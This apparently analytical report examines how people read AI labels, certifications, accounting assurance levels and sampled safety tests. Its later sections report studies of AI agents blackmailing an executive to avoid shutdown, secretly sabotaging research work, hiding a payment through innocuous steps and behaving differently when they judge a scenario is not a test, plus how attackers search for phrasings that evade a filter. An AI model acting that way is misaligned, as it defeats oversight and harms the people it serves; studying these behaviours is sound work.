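In Pfeuffer's experiment, 100 German speakers each looked at 16 imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a randomly assigned label, some had none, and half had an advertising slogan. Trust, acceptance of the product and intention to use it all rose steadily as the label went from red to green. Participants would also pay more for a product with a higher level. The slogans made no difference to trust, even for products without a label, where the data were about six times more likely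 if the slogans had no effect than if they had one. The labels didn't change what people thought of the brand.

Participants had read short descriptions of the European Commission's seven criteria and knew that the colour showed how fully a product met all of them together. Pfeuffer didn't specify where yellow ended and green began, or how the seven results were combined into one colour, because she didn't want the details of a scoring rule to affect the answers. The results therefore show that people can read a traffic light and respond in the right direction, but not that they know what a product must do to be rated green, because the study didn't define this.

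Unlabelled products got about the same ratings as products with a yellow label. Pfeuffer (2025), *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, had found the same for privacy and data security labels in an earlier experiment with 102 people. In that study, people rated the products before they learned that labels existed, so the red and green examples can't explain the result.

A middling rating is a reasonable guess about a fridge one knows nothing about, so Pfeuffer goes a little far in treating it as a bias and an argument for labels. Whether the guess is too generous depends on what unlabelled fridges are really like. The finding does matter for companies with poor results, because if people assume an unlabelled product is middling, a maker facing a red label does better with no label at all. In a voluntary scheme with several levels, most products that would earn a red label would probably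 go unlabelled, and yellow would become the worst grade that anyone sees.

The earlier experiment also compared graphical labels with text. Although both versions conveyed the same levels, people trusted products with text labels more and felt less anxious about them, yet would pay more for products with graphical ones. *Beyond Black Boxes* similarly found that listing the seven principles on the label raised trust in MyJob's competence by about half a point. Readers can learn from such a list which principles the certifier looked for, but not how thoroughly the certifier checked for them. The more trusted format didn't come with stronger evidence about the product in either experiment.

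### What people take the words to mean

Few of these experiments asked participants to explain what a label meant, though focus groups for the British government came closer. For *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), Thinks Insight & Strategy discussed common terms with 35 people in two sessions a week apart, using examples such as driverless cars. The researchers then rated how reassuring each term was.

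| Term | Reassurance | How participants took it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | High | Practical protection, such as seat belts and airbags |
| Validation | High | An official and independent check |
| Legally compliant | High | The law stands behind the product |
| Performance testing | Medium | Something a company does to improve its own product |
| Audit | Medium | Thorough, regular checks, though it isn't clear by whom |
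| Formal verification | Low | Jargon that needs more explanation |
| Compliance audit | Low | Vague and overly technical |

How reassuring participants found a term had little to do with the strength of the evidence it described. They found "formal verification" among the least reassuring terms, although it means proving mathematically that software meets a specification, which within its scope is stronger evidence than any number of test runs. They found "legally compliant" much more reassuring than "compliance audit", even though a maker can call its own product legally compliant and an audit is a check on that claim. Participants liked "validation" partly because the explanation they read mentioned an independent check. But a company can honestly say it validated its own product, and readers may then wrongly assume that an outsider did the checking. Participants also often took "governance"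 to mean laws, when it referred to a company's internal rules.

In research by Thinks Insight & Strategy, most participants needed no further information once they knew a product was certified, provided the certifier was independent and expert. They also took the padlock symbol on websites to mean that someone had checked the site and that it was safe, although it shows only that the connection is encrypted. Thinks concluded that the public neither want nor need detailed information to trust an AI system. That may be true of trust, but the government had asked how to enable "justified public trust", and the padlock example shows that people can trust a symbol without good reason.

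Technical knowledge doesn't prevent misreadings. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 interviewees a label, modelled on the EU's energy labels, that graded image-recognition models on accuracy, robustness, speed and power use. The interviewees liked it, and one compared using it to shopping for a washing machine. But the researchers marked 18 passages in the transcripts where people misunderstood or were confused by robustness, 15 for accuracy and 20 for how the separate results made up an overall grade. One interviewee asked what it meant for him when something was green. Another, who works with AI services, thought robustness meant that the model "hallucinates very little", when it measured how well the model performs on deliberately altered images.

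Those errors matter for safety labels because certifiers also use the word "robust". A buyer who made the same mistake about Marlow's filter would think that a good robustness grade accounted for ordinary misses, when it measured only how well the filter resisted people trying to evade it. Fischer and colleagues also noticed that the label changed what people cared about. Interviewees who had said little about energy use at the start gave it as much attention as accuracy once both appeared on the label. If labels direct attention this way, buyers may overlook risks that are missing from them.

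### Where experts and lay users differ

Interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users offer the most direct comparison of the two groups. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, an AI vendor's summary of the study, lay users saw certification more positively and treated it as a clear sign that they could trust a system. Experts were more sceptical, and their trust depended on how robust the certification process was.

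Lay users and experts both preferred independent certifiers, and only one lay user favoured private companies. Lay users wanted certified systems reviewed every year, much like a car inspection, while experts wanted a new check whenever the system was updated. The experts' answer fits AI products better. A lay user who sees a one-year certificate may assume that the evidence stays valid for a year.

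To deal with fake certificates, experts favored technical safeguards such as cryptographic labels, while lay users favored strict laws and criminal penalties. For medical AI, experts also wanted certifiers to assess the doctor and the system working together. A certificate for the system alone doesn't cover how doctors respond to the system's mistakes, and the certificate may change how they respond.

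The interviews couldn't test whether the experts' scepticism would help them choose better products. Pfeuffer's 2026 experiment offers a small hint that knowledge helps, because people who rated their own AI skills higher trusted products labelled green more and those labelled red less. However, Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so these responses don't show that they judged the products more accurately. A knowledgeable person who relies heavily on a label will also be more badly misled when the label is wrong.

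### When a certified system makes mistakes

To find out whether a label leads to well-placed trust, researchers have to vary the quality of the system as well as the label. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the same vendor, OwnYourAI, describes an experiment that varied both. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The system was either reliable or unreliable, and only some participants learned that it was certified.

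Before using an AI system, people trusted it more if it was certified (an average of 3.53, against 3.19 without certification) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). They had not yet seen the system work, so an unreliable system benefited as much from certification as a reliable one. After people had used the system, certification no longer directly affected trust or vigilance, and reliability mattered most. Certification did indirectly lower trust in unreliable systems, because people felt more let down when one was certified.

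Experience can therefore correct the impression a misleading label gives, provided that users notice the mistakes. Someone sorting images has a fair chance of noticing them. A shop that uses Marlow's filter may not learn for months that an attachment with a customer's card number got through, and users may have no useful experience at all of rare catastrophic failures. In those cases, the extra trust and lower vigilance that the label first produced could last as long as users keep the product.

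OwnYourAI also reports that certification helped people rely on the AI appropriately, especially when the system was unreliable, because they followed its correct advice more often. This is an improvement only if they didn't also follow its wrong advice more often. The summary gives no result for wrong advice, so the claim of better reliance is only half supported. Suppose a user and the AI disagree on 20 images, and each is right about ten. If a certificate leads the user to accept the AI's answer on eight of the ten images where the AI is right, up from six, the user gets two more images right. If it also leads them to accept eight of the AI's ten wrong answers, up from six, they get two more images wrong, and their overall accuracy doesn't change.

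### A comparison that nobody seems to have made

None of these studies gave participants a demo, a self-attestation and a certificate for the same AI system and measured what they thought each one established, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. Kahdan and colleagues came closest by comparing self-certification with outside certification, but they didn't include a demo, and they measured how trustworthy the AI seemed, not what people thought each certification established.

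Several of the results suggest that people would trust a demo more than they should. In the British focus groups, safety tests didn't persuade some participants to get into a driverless car, and many wanted to see other people using one first. One of Fischer and colleagues' interviewees would rather test a model himself than rely on a label, and another cared more about how well a model works than who published it. In the bacteria experiment, seeing the system at work outweighed the certificate. These people were right to value experience, because experience includes the failures. A demo looks much like experience, but its maker has chosen which runs to show. A viewer who has just watched Marlow's filter stop a leak may still feel that they have seen for themselves that it works.

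## Do readers notice the difference between levels of assurance?

Most experiments on AI labels compare a product that has a label with one that doesn't. Accounting researchers have also compared a weaker check with a stronger one, because accountants sell assurance at two levels and must tell readers which one they are getting. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI audits, so the evidence comes from experiments with company reports on water use, greenhouse gases and bribery.

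### Limited and reasonable assurance

For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of approving a materially wrong claim acceptably low. A claim is materially wrong if it is wrong by enough to affect a reader's decisions. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, the risk of approving such a claim never falls to zero, so no accountant can offer absolute assurance. For limited assurance, the accountant does fewer or different tests, or takes smaller samples. The threshold for a material error is the same, but the accountant is more likely to miss one.

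Reasonable and limited assurance lead to differently worded conclusions. Suppose an accountant checks Marlow's claim that its filter stopped 96% of the leaks in its simulated conversations. In a reasonable-assurance report, the accountant gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, Marlow's figure is fairly stated." In a limited-assurance report, the conclusion is worded negatively, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe Marlow's figure is materially misstated."

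The negative sentence can be true because the figure is right or because the accountant checked too little to find an error. Suppose 2% of the leaks that Marlow recorded as blocked actually got through. The true figure would be about 94%, below the 95% that Marlow's own policy requires. An accountant who checks 150 of those records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, while one who checks 25 has a 40% chance. If neither finds an error, both can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention.

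Limited assurance can also involve very different amounts of work. ICAEW requires only that it give less comfort than reasonable assurance and that the comfort still be meaningful. When accountants review a company's half-year accounts, they mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit the trend. This works fairly well because they already know the books from the annual audit. But a carbon footprint may come from one person's spreadsheet, and there may be no reliable trend to compare it with. AI safety figures are usually more like the carbon footprint, so the same amount of questioning would probably reveal less.

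Brundage and colleagues cite the two accounting levels as a precedent for their AI Assurance Levels, the lowest of which, AAL-1, is also called limited assurance.

### Students and auditors with the same report

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers appreciate how much weaker limited assurance is than reasonable assurance. They recruited 117 MBA students to stand in for ordinary investors and 110 auditors averaging almost nine years' experience. All participants read that Alpha, a fictional electronics company under pressure to use less fresh water, had reported beating its target. They then read an accountant's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance. The limited version explained that a review is much narrower than an examination and that the accountant was not expressing an opinion.

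Participants then rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that Alpha's water disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The researchers averaged the three ratings.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| Students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The students trusted limited assurance less than reasonable assurance, but the drop was only about half as large as the auditors'. With limited assurance, the students were 0.69 points more confident than the auditors (p = 0.040, where p is the chance of a difference at least that big if the two groups agreed). With reasonable assurance, the two groups had no detectable difference in confidence (p = 0.665).

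Careless reading probably doesn't explain this. Before giving their ratings, participants had to answer questions about the report correctly, including its level of assurance. Anyone who got one wrong received feedback and had to try again. The students therefore knew they had read a limited-assurance report, but they still had more faith in it than people who do such work did. Readers outside the study don't have to pass a quiz, so their confidence may depend even less on the level of assurance.

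The study's third variable was whether Alpha had written its report for investors or for a wider public including employees and customers. This made no difference to anyone's confidence, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on one style of reporting.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the summary implies. The p-value of 0.042 for the gap being wider for limited than for reasonable assurance comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. The gap of 0.69 is also small compared with the disagreement within each group, where the standard deviation for limited assurance was about 1.9 points. A larger study would be needed to estimate the size of the gap reliably.

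The gap between students and auditors also varied across the three questions. With limited assurance, the students' published averages were about 0.9 points higher than the auditors' on whether the disclosure was fairly stated and accurate, but only about 0.2 points higher on whether it was complete. Perhaps readers already suspect companies of leaving things out, but are worse at judging how well someone has checked what companies do disclose.

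Bhaskar and colleagues note that most large American companies that pay for assurance on their sustainability reports buy limited assurance. The students therefore overrated the level investors see most often.

### Readers who saw no difference

Less specialised readers may not distinguish between levels of assurance at all. In *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance on the believability*, Sheldon and Jenkins (2020) analysed answers from 153 Americans recruited online. Participants read about the greenhouse gas emissions of an imaginary drinks company, which were either much better or much worse than the industry average. Some saw an accountant's report with limited or reasonable assurance, and others saw no report.

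On a scale from −3 to 3, the average believability rating was 1.77 with no assurance, 1.77 with limited assurance and 1.80 with reasonable assurance. The difference between limited and reasonable assurance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.881).

When the company reported good results, limited assurance raised the rating from 1.44 to 2.08. Reasonable assurance raised it only to 1.65, which was not a significant change. The difference between the two levels was not significant either, and the groups had only 18 to 33 members, so these results don't show that people prefer limited assurance, the weaker check.

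One reason for the flat result may be that people assume somebody has checked a report even when nobody has. Sheldon and Jenkins asked the 67 participants who had seen no accountant's report how far anyone had verified the emissions figures. Of these, 62 thought there had been some verification, and 52 thought there had been at least a moderate amount. The question may have encouraged this, since asking "how far" implies that there was some verification. Still, if readers already believe that a company's figures have been checked, an assurance report adds little.

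Assurance also made bad results look better. Participants who read about the heavily polluting company found it a less unattractive investment if an accountant had assured its figures, at either level, even though the accountant had confirmed that its emissions were high. Readers of an AI audit could make the same mistake by giving the developer credit for being audited while overlooking what the auditors found.

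Professional analysts did better, with some important exceptions. In *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, Quick and Yalçin (2025) asked financial analysts in Turkey about a fictional construction company's anti-bribery report. On a scale from 1 to 7, the analysts rated the level of assurance higher for reasonable assurance than for limited assurance (5.15 against 4.30). They also relied on the report more when it had reasonable assurance (5.34 against 4.74).

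But the level of assurance made no significant difference to whether analysts would recommend the company's shares, how they rated its credit risk or whether they would invest their own money. Analysts can apparently recognise a better check without acting on it. That may be sensible if a bribery report has little bearing on a share's value.

The higher level increased reliance, from 4.30 to 5.57, only when the assurance came from a firm that did not already audit the company's accounts. When the company's regular auditor provided it, reliance was 5.17 at the limited level and 5.13 at the reasonable level. The analysts considered the regular auditor more competent, so they may have trusted the familiar firm even when its check was weaker.

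These results also come from the most attentive half of the sample. Of the 237 analysts who answered, 84 gave the wrong answer when asked whether anyone had provided assurance on the bribery report, and another 37 got the provider wrong. Quick and Yalçin left out both groups. When they included these analysts, the effect of the assurance level was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.466).

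Excluding inattentive participants is normal in experiments and makes sense if the aim is to learn how people respond to a report they have understood. But the excluded answers may be more informative for predicting how busy professionals respond to real reports. Of the 52 analysts whose version had no assurance on the bribery report, 29 failed the checks. All of them had read that a large firm had approved the company's accounts for six years, and some may have assumed that the approval also covered the bribery report.

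Earlier experiments disagree as well. Sheldon and Jenkins describe one by Hasan and colleagues in which shareholders could distinguish high assurance from three of four versions of a moderate-assurance report, and one by Hodge and colleagues in which the level of assurance had no overall effect. In a third, by Rivière-Giordano and colleagues, financial analysts were less likely to recommend a company with a low level of assurance than one with none. The Turkish analysts, by contrast, preferred limited assurance to none. If Rivière-Giordano's analysts are typical, a company has a reason to publish its figures with no assurance rather than a low level of it.

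(The literature itself gets the levels mixed up. Quick and Yalçin cite Sheldon and Jenkins as finding a benefit only from reasonable assurance, when the benefit they found came only from limited assurance.)

### Labels, conclusions and descriptions of the work

Readers can gauge the strength of an assurance report from its label, such as "limited assurance", from the positive or negative form of its conclusion, and usually from a description of the work behind them. The description is the most direct evidence of what the accountant did, so a careful reader would give it the most weight.

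*Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* (Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney, 2020) varied the assurance label, the conclusion and the procedures described in a report on greenhouse gas emissions. Some versions included a procedure that the researchers considered essential for reasonable assurance, while others explicitly said that the accountant had not done it. This difference had no significant effect on readers' confidence. A reasonable-assurance label and a positive conclusion each raised confidence, and their effects were additive.

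That result is awkward for ICAEW, which recommends that accountants describe their work in plain English because limited assurance can mean so many things. The advice still helps specialists who know which procedures matter, and a written description makes it easier to hold an accountant responsible. But most readers can't tell an essential test from a minor one. If an assessor wrote "we did not test attachments" in a report on Marlow's filter, a shop that had never thought about attachments might overlook the statement.

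A contrasting statement explains the level of assurance in a report by comparing it with the other level. For instance, it might explain that a review is much narrower than an examination and gives less assurance. Sheldon and Jenkins discuss a 2012 experiment in which Low and Boo tested such statements. Low and Boo varied which reports included one and compared readers who knew more about assurance with readers who knew less.

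| Reports with a contrasting statement | Could less informed readers tell the levels apart? | Could more informed readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Limited assurance only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

American standards, which correspond to the middle row, require a limited-assurance report to mention the higher level but don't require a reasonable-assurance report to mention the lower one. Low and Boo's less informed readers needed the comparison in both kinds of report. One likely explanation is that "reasonable" sounds modest in everyday English. A reader told that an accountant has obtained "reasonable assurance" could easily take it for a middling grade, and would find nothing in the report to correct that impression.

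This may also help explain why the MBA students distinguished the levels and the online participants didn't. The limited-assurance report mentioned the higher level in both experiments. The students probably knew more about business reports, which would put them in the right-hand column of the table. But they had also answered questions about the level before giving their ratings, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from their knowledge and how much from those questions.

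Contrasting statements also have limits, because a reader can know that one check is weaker than another without knowing how much weaker. Bhaskar's students read such a statement and understood which level of assurance they had, but were still more confident than the auditors.

### The wider expectation gap

Misreading limited assurance is one case of the expectation gap, the difference between what readers think a check established and what it did establish. Researchers have studied this gap for almost fifty years in ordinary financial audits, which give reasonable assurance. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviewed surveys from dozens of countries and found that the most common disagreement is over fraud. Readers expect auditors to prevent or uncover it, while auditors see their responsibility as much narrower.

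Many readers want more assurance than any audit can give. In a 1994 survey of American investors by Epstein and Geiger, 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts were free of material errors, and 71% wanted absolute assurance that they were free of fraud. Others misjudge which information an audit covers. Bedard and colleagues found in 2012 that many investors, including professionals, thought auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when they hadn't. Sheldon and Jenkins's participants made a similar assumption about emissions.

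It would be wrong to put the whole gap down to ignorance. In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Porter divided it into three parts:

- Half came from standards that asked less of auditors than people could reasonably expect.
- 34% came from unreasonable expectations.
- 16% came from auditors who seemed to fall short of existing standards.

A 2017 study in Libya found almost the same split. On these figures, informing readers better would close only about a third of the gap, and closing the rest would require better audits. The history of fraud detection supports this. Finding fraud was once the main purpose of an audit. The profession later moved away from it, but after repeated scandals regulators gave auditors more responsibility for fraud again. Although the public had misunderstood the rules, it was arguably right that they should have required more of auditors.

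Explaining audits to readers helps somewhat. Students who take an auditing course usually end up with views closer to those of auditors, though Quick points out that teaching millions of readers this way is impractical. Longer audit reports tend to correct misunderstandings about the topics they discuss, but Hatherly, Innes and Brown found in 1991 that a longer report also raised expectations about matters it didn't mention. Readers seem to have taken the extra detail as a sign of a better audit overall. An AI developer could similarly make its testing seem better by publishing a longer system card, without doing any more testing.

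### From water use to AI systems

Auditors' answers are a useful benchmark, but they may be wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues call them "descriptive rather than normatively correct". The experiment can't show whether the students or the auditors were closer to the truth, because it used an imaginary company and so has no data on how often disclosures with limited assurance turn out to be materially wrong. Auditors may be too cautious about limited assurance because they can be sued when things go wrong, and too confident about reasonable assurance because it is their main product. The two groups agreed about reasonable assurance, but both could be mistaken.

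Even so, auditors know how little work a limited check can involve. When people who know less about these checks trust them more, they are most likely overestimating them.

AI doesn't yet have a comparable benchmark. Accountants' average answer is a useful one because they share standards and training. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at AI systems as a whole, found that over half of the documents it covered did not specify a role for the auditor. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and the review concluded that such audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. Two AI assessors might disagree more about what a "limited" audit establishes than Bhaskar's students and auditors did.

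The subject matter also differs. An auditor can check a company's figure for past water use against meter readings and bills, whereas claims about AI safety often concern what a system might do in future, under conditions that nobody has tried. Readers may also expect more of AI audits. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) predicted an expectation gap if society wants AI services to work "100% correctly and be safe", particularly where auditors can examine only a company's internal controls, not the AI itself.

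Of the two main findings, overconfidence in the weaker level seems more likely to carry over to AI. It only requires readers who don't know how little work a check involved, and that is common in AI. The agreement at the higher level may not carry over, because investors have had generations to form a rough idea of what an ordinary audit is worth, while an AI audit at a "high" level would be new to nearly everyone.

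*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies the two levels of assurance to auditors who work inside AI companies. These auditors would normally aim for reasonable assurance, though some standards let them give limited assurance, for example when they have limited access to evidence. The managers and board members who receive their reports can ask them what "limited" meant, which a customer reading a published summary usually can't do.

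One report may also contain both levels. *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (Sheldon, 2016) describes hybrid reports, in which accountants give reasonable assurance on some of a company's disclosures and limited assurance on others. Hybrid reports would suit AI, because it is much easier to confirm that a developer ran the tests in its safety policy than that its safeguards work. But a reader who remembers only the higher level, reasonable assurance, would apply it to the claim about safeguards too.

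The accountants' wording would also cause problems in AI reports. In accounting, a negative conclusion means the accountant did less work. AI evaluators often write "we found no evidence that the model can do this" because even a long search can hardly prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Someone used to accounting reports might therefore undervalue a thorough search. If Vera-Muñoz and colleagues' result also holds for AI, an evaluator who wrote "in our opinion, the model is safe to release" after a few days of testing would inspire more confidence than one who spent a year on the same model and wrote "we found no evidence of danger".

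## How does evidence from a sample come to be read as assurance about a whole system?

A reader can know exactly what a tester did and still conclude too much from the result. Testers try some of the inputs an AI system might receive, on one version in one set-up, but the reader wants to know what the system will do in all other cases. Whether the result can support conclusions about those cases depends on how the tester chose the inputs and whether the tested system is the one the reader is concerned with.

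### Ten demos and 300 trials

Suppose a competitor of Marlow's sells a filter that misses 80% of leaks, films ten attempts and publishes the best one. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the competitor has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean video. Marlow's filter stops 96% of leaks and is almost certain to produce one too, so a clean video barely helps a shop choose between them. If both companies had to publish their first attempt whatever the result, a clean video would be nearly five times as likely from Marlow (96% against 20%).

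Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of trials in advance and counting every result. Suppose a tester sends 300 messages that leak customer data, and the filter stops them all. The true miss rate could still be 1%, since a filter with that rate would stop 300 in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%, which can be estimated by dividing three by the number of clean trials. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 10,000 leaks per million attempts by the agent to send something it shouldn't. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean trials.

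Readers of AI test reports could easily take "300 out of 300" to mean "never", though no experiment seems to have checked whether they do. They could misread a pass mark in a similar way. Marlow's filter passed the industry test by missing 7 of 500 leaks, or 1.4%, when the limit was 2%. But a filter with a true miss rate of 2.6% would miss 7 or fewer about one time in twenty, so the pass doesn't prove that the filter's long-run miss rate is under 2%.

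All these figures assume the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't help predict the next. This assumption fails if the tester wrote ten messages and made 30 copies of each with different customer names. A filter that stops one copy will probably stop the other 29, so the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Marlow's filter missed 31% of leaks in attachments but only 4% of leaks overall. Suppose 2% of the simulated leaks were in attachments. The filter then missed about 3.4% of the others, and the same filter would miss about 17% of all leaks in a shop where half of them are in attachments.

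Unpublished tests also matter. If the true miss rate is 1% and Marlow runs the 300-message test 20 times, it has a nearly two-in-three chance of getting at least one perfect score to put in its brochure.

Attackers deliberately break both assumptions by looking for inputs that fail. Suppose only one phrasing in a thousand gets past the filter. An attacker with a program that tries 5,000 phrasings at random has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse that phrasing, and the filter will miss close to 100% of that attacker's messages. A test on ordinary messages would not predict this, even if it measured the one-in-a-thousand rate perfectly. For deliberate attacks, it is more useful to know how long skilled people needed to get past the filter.

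### The four abstraction errors

A better sample doesn't help if the reader applies the result to the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which readers mistake a part for the whole company. They say these errors aren't rare, but they base this on how AI companies work rather than on a count of readers who made them. Their argument makes the errors plausible, and the conditions for them are easy to find.

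Portfolio blindness comes from auditing the most visible or best-behaved system. An AI developer also runs unfinished versions, research models, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, an auditor could have correctly reported that Claude's public filters against biological weapons worked, but a reader would have been wrong to assume that this covered Anthropic's contractors, who used Claude without those filters.

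Configuration drift happens when the settings around a model change while the model stays the same. The company may give the model a new tool, relax a filter or route some users to a different model. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments in which AI agents had a chance to blackmail a fictional executive. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. The figure fell to 37% when the researchers added three lines of instructions forbidding it to endanger people, use private affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from no blackmail to 12% after a small addition to its prompt. An audit of either model could be out of date as soon as a customer edited the instructions.

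The third error is to assume that a system is safe because each part is safe. Marlow's filter checks each message separately. If the agent sends a customer's street in one email and the house number in the next, both may pass, and the recipient has the address. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a simulation. A founder who was closing a startup asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to send investors a final figure, write a short, friendly reply to one who questioned it, and tidy a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 did all of this, and together the steps hid a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment, so a tester who tried that request alone would have recorded a success.

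This error can also make a system look worse than it is. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls may keep a system's risk low even if its underlying model has worrying abilities, so an alarming test result for the model alone doesn't establish how risky the product is.

Security boundaries can mislead in the same way. A company may protect its public service well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on poorly guarded servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. For Marlow, the weak spot might be the log of blocked messages, because it contains every leak the filter stops and a test of outgoing email would not cover it.

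Buyers who mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a product certificate make a similar error. Lawmakers can also require audits that cover too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Old results and fruitless searches

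Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A fixed expiry date is a poor substitute because it doesn't depend on what has changed in the system. Last month's 300 trials are still good evidence if Marlow corrects a spelling mistake in the filter's settings page, but they may be very weak evidence if it replaces the model inside the filter, even though the certificate is valid for another eleven months. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of change has happened, since companies frequently update their systems without giving assessors access to check the new version.

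Readers can also easily mistake "We found no evidence of leaks" for "there were no leaks". How far the first statement supports the second depends on how likely the search was to find a leak if there was one. Suppose Marlow's filter lets through 30 messages that contain leaks, and Marlow reviews a random 2% of all the messages let through. The chance that reviewers see none of the 30, so that Marlow can truthfully say its monitoring found nothing, is 0.98^30, or about 55%.

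A small test can also reassure readers by finding no cases of a behaviour. In another of their scenarios, Lynch and colleagues gave AI agents a research job that the agents had reason to object to, and recorded whether they secretly sabotaged it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did, but with only 20 runs each, the 95% upper bound on each model's sabotage rate is about 14%. Pooling their runs lowers the bound to 1.5%, but only by treating models from five companies as if they were one model. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but aren't enough to rank the models.

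Whether readers of AI reports often confuse a failed search with proof of absence is another question that nobody seems to have tested.

### The 96% blackmail rate

Some misreadings are documented, and the best-known one, of a blackmail result, makes AI look more dangerous than the evidence does. The result first appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic then ran the experiment on 16 models from several companies.

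Each model played an email agent at a fictional firm, with instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that day and replace it with one that had different goals. To close off other ways of preventing this, the researchers included emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that any successor would agree with him. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Every rate comes from 100 runs.

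| Model | Conflicting goals and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 0% |

The table shows how much the rates depend on the scenario. Even the 96% is precise only for the prompt tested. If Anthropic repeated that prompt thousands of times, Claude Opus 4 would probably blackmail the executive in 90% to 99% of runs. The figure can't be extended to other prompts, because the researchers searched for a prompt that made models fail rather than drawing one at random from the work that email agents do. A company that publishes its best demo also selects its evidence, but to show its system succeeding.

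Converting the 96% into a rate in actual use also requires knowing how often agents end up in such a situation, which the experiment didn't estimate and wasn't meant to. If that happened in one job in a million (an invented figure), Claude Opus 4 would blackmail somebody in this way in about one job in a million. Anthropic wrote that its research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously". It added that real deployments usually offer more options, that the prompts put the important facts unnaturally close together, and that it knew of no real cases.

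Few of these caveats fit in a headline. In the Fortune article *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) included the condition "when their goals or existence is threatened", but the headline omitted that the threat was fictional and that the researchers had removed the alternatives. Nolan stated both facts in the article and quoted Anthropic at some length, but also wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. That was the median of the 16 models, four of which had rates of 15% or less. Anthropic may have contributed to this error, because the first chart in its write-up shows only five models, and DeepSeek-R1 is the lowest of them.

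Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported blackmail in up to 96% "of relevant scenarios". A reader would naturally take this to mean 96 out of a hundred different situations, but Anthropic had run one situation a hundred times.

Neither article states outright that Claude resorts to blackmail this often in ordinary use, but they left out or changed the details that would stop a reader from thinking so. Only these omissions and changes are documented, not what readers came to believe.

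Dismissing the experiment because the scenario was contrived would be just as wrong, since one run is enough to prove that a model can resort to blackmail. The measured rates might even understate how often models would do so in a real situation. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion from this, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour. At least one related incident has since occurred outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues recount that an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software project volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him reverse the decision.

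*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a response on the forum LessWrong, defends such tests but calls for a way to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action. Researchers could then compare their own prompts with those that businesses write. This comparison wouldn't show how often an agent finds compromising emails, but it would narrow the gap between testing and business use.

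Good results on the same tests need the same caution. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in testing and get perfect scores on Anthropic's evaluations for this kind of misbehaviour. This is real progress on those scenarios, but Anthropic has said that when it started on the problem, it wasn't clear which fixes would carry over to situations it hadn't caught. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, five later Claude models each blocked or altered the work without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, though they told the team what they had done. The claim that Claude no longer blackmails people in these tests is therefore well supported, but it would be false to say that Claude no longer acts against its users' wishes.

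### The scope of a machine-checked proof

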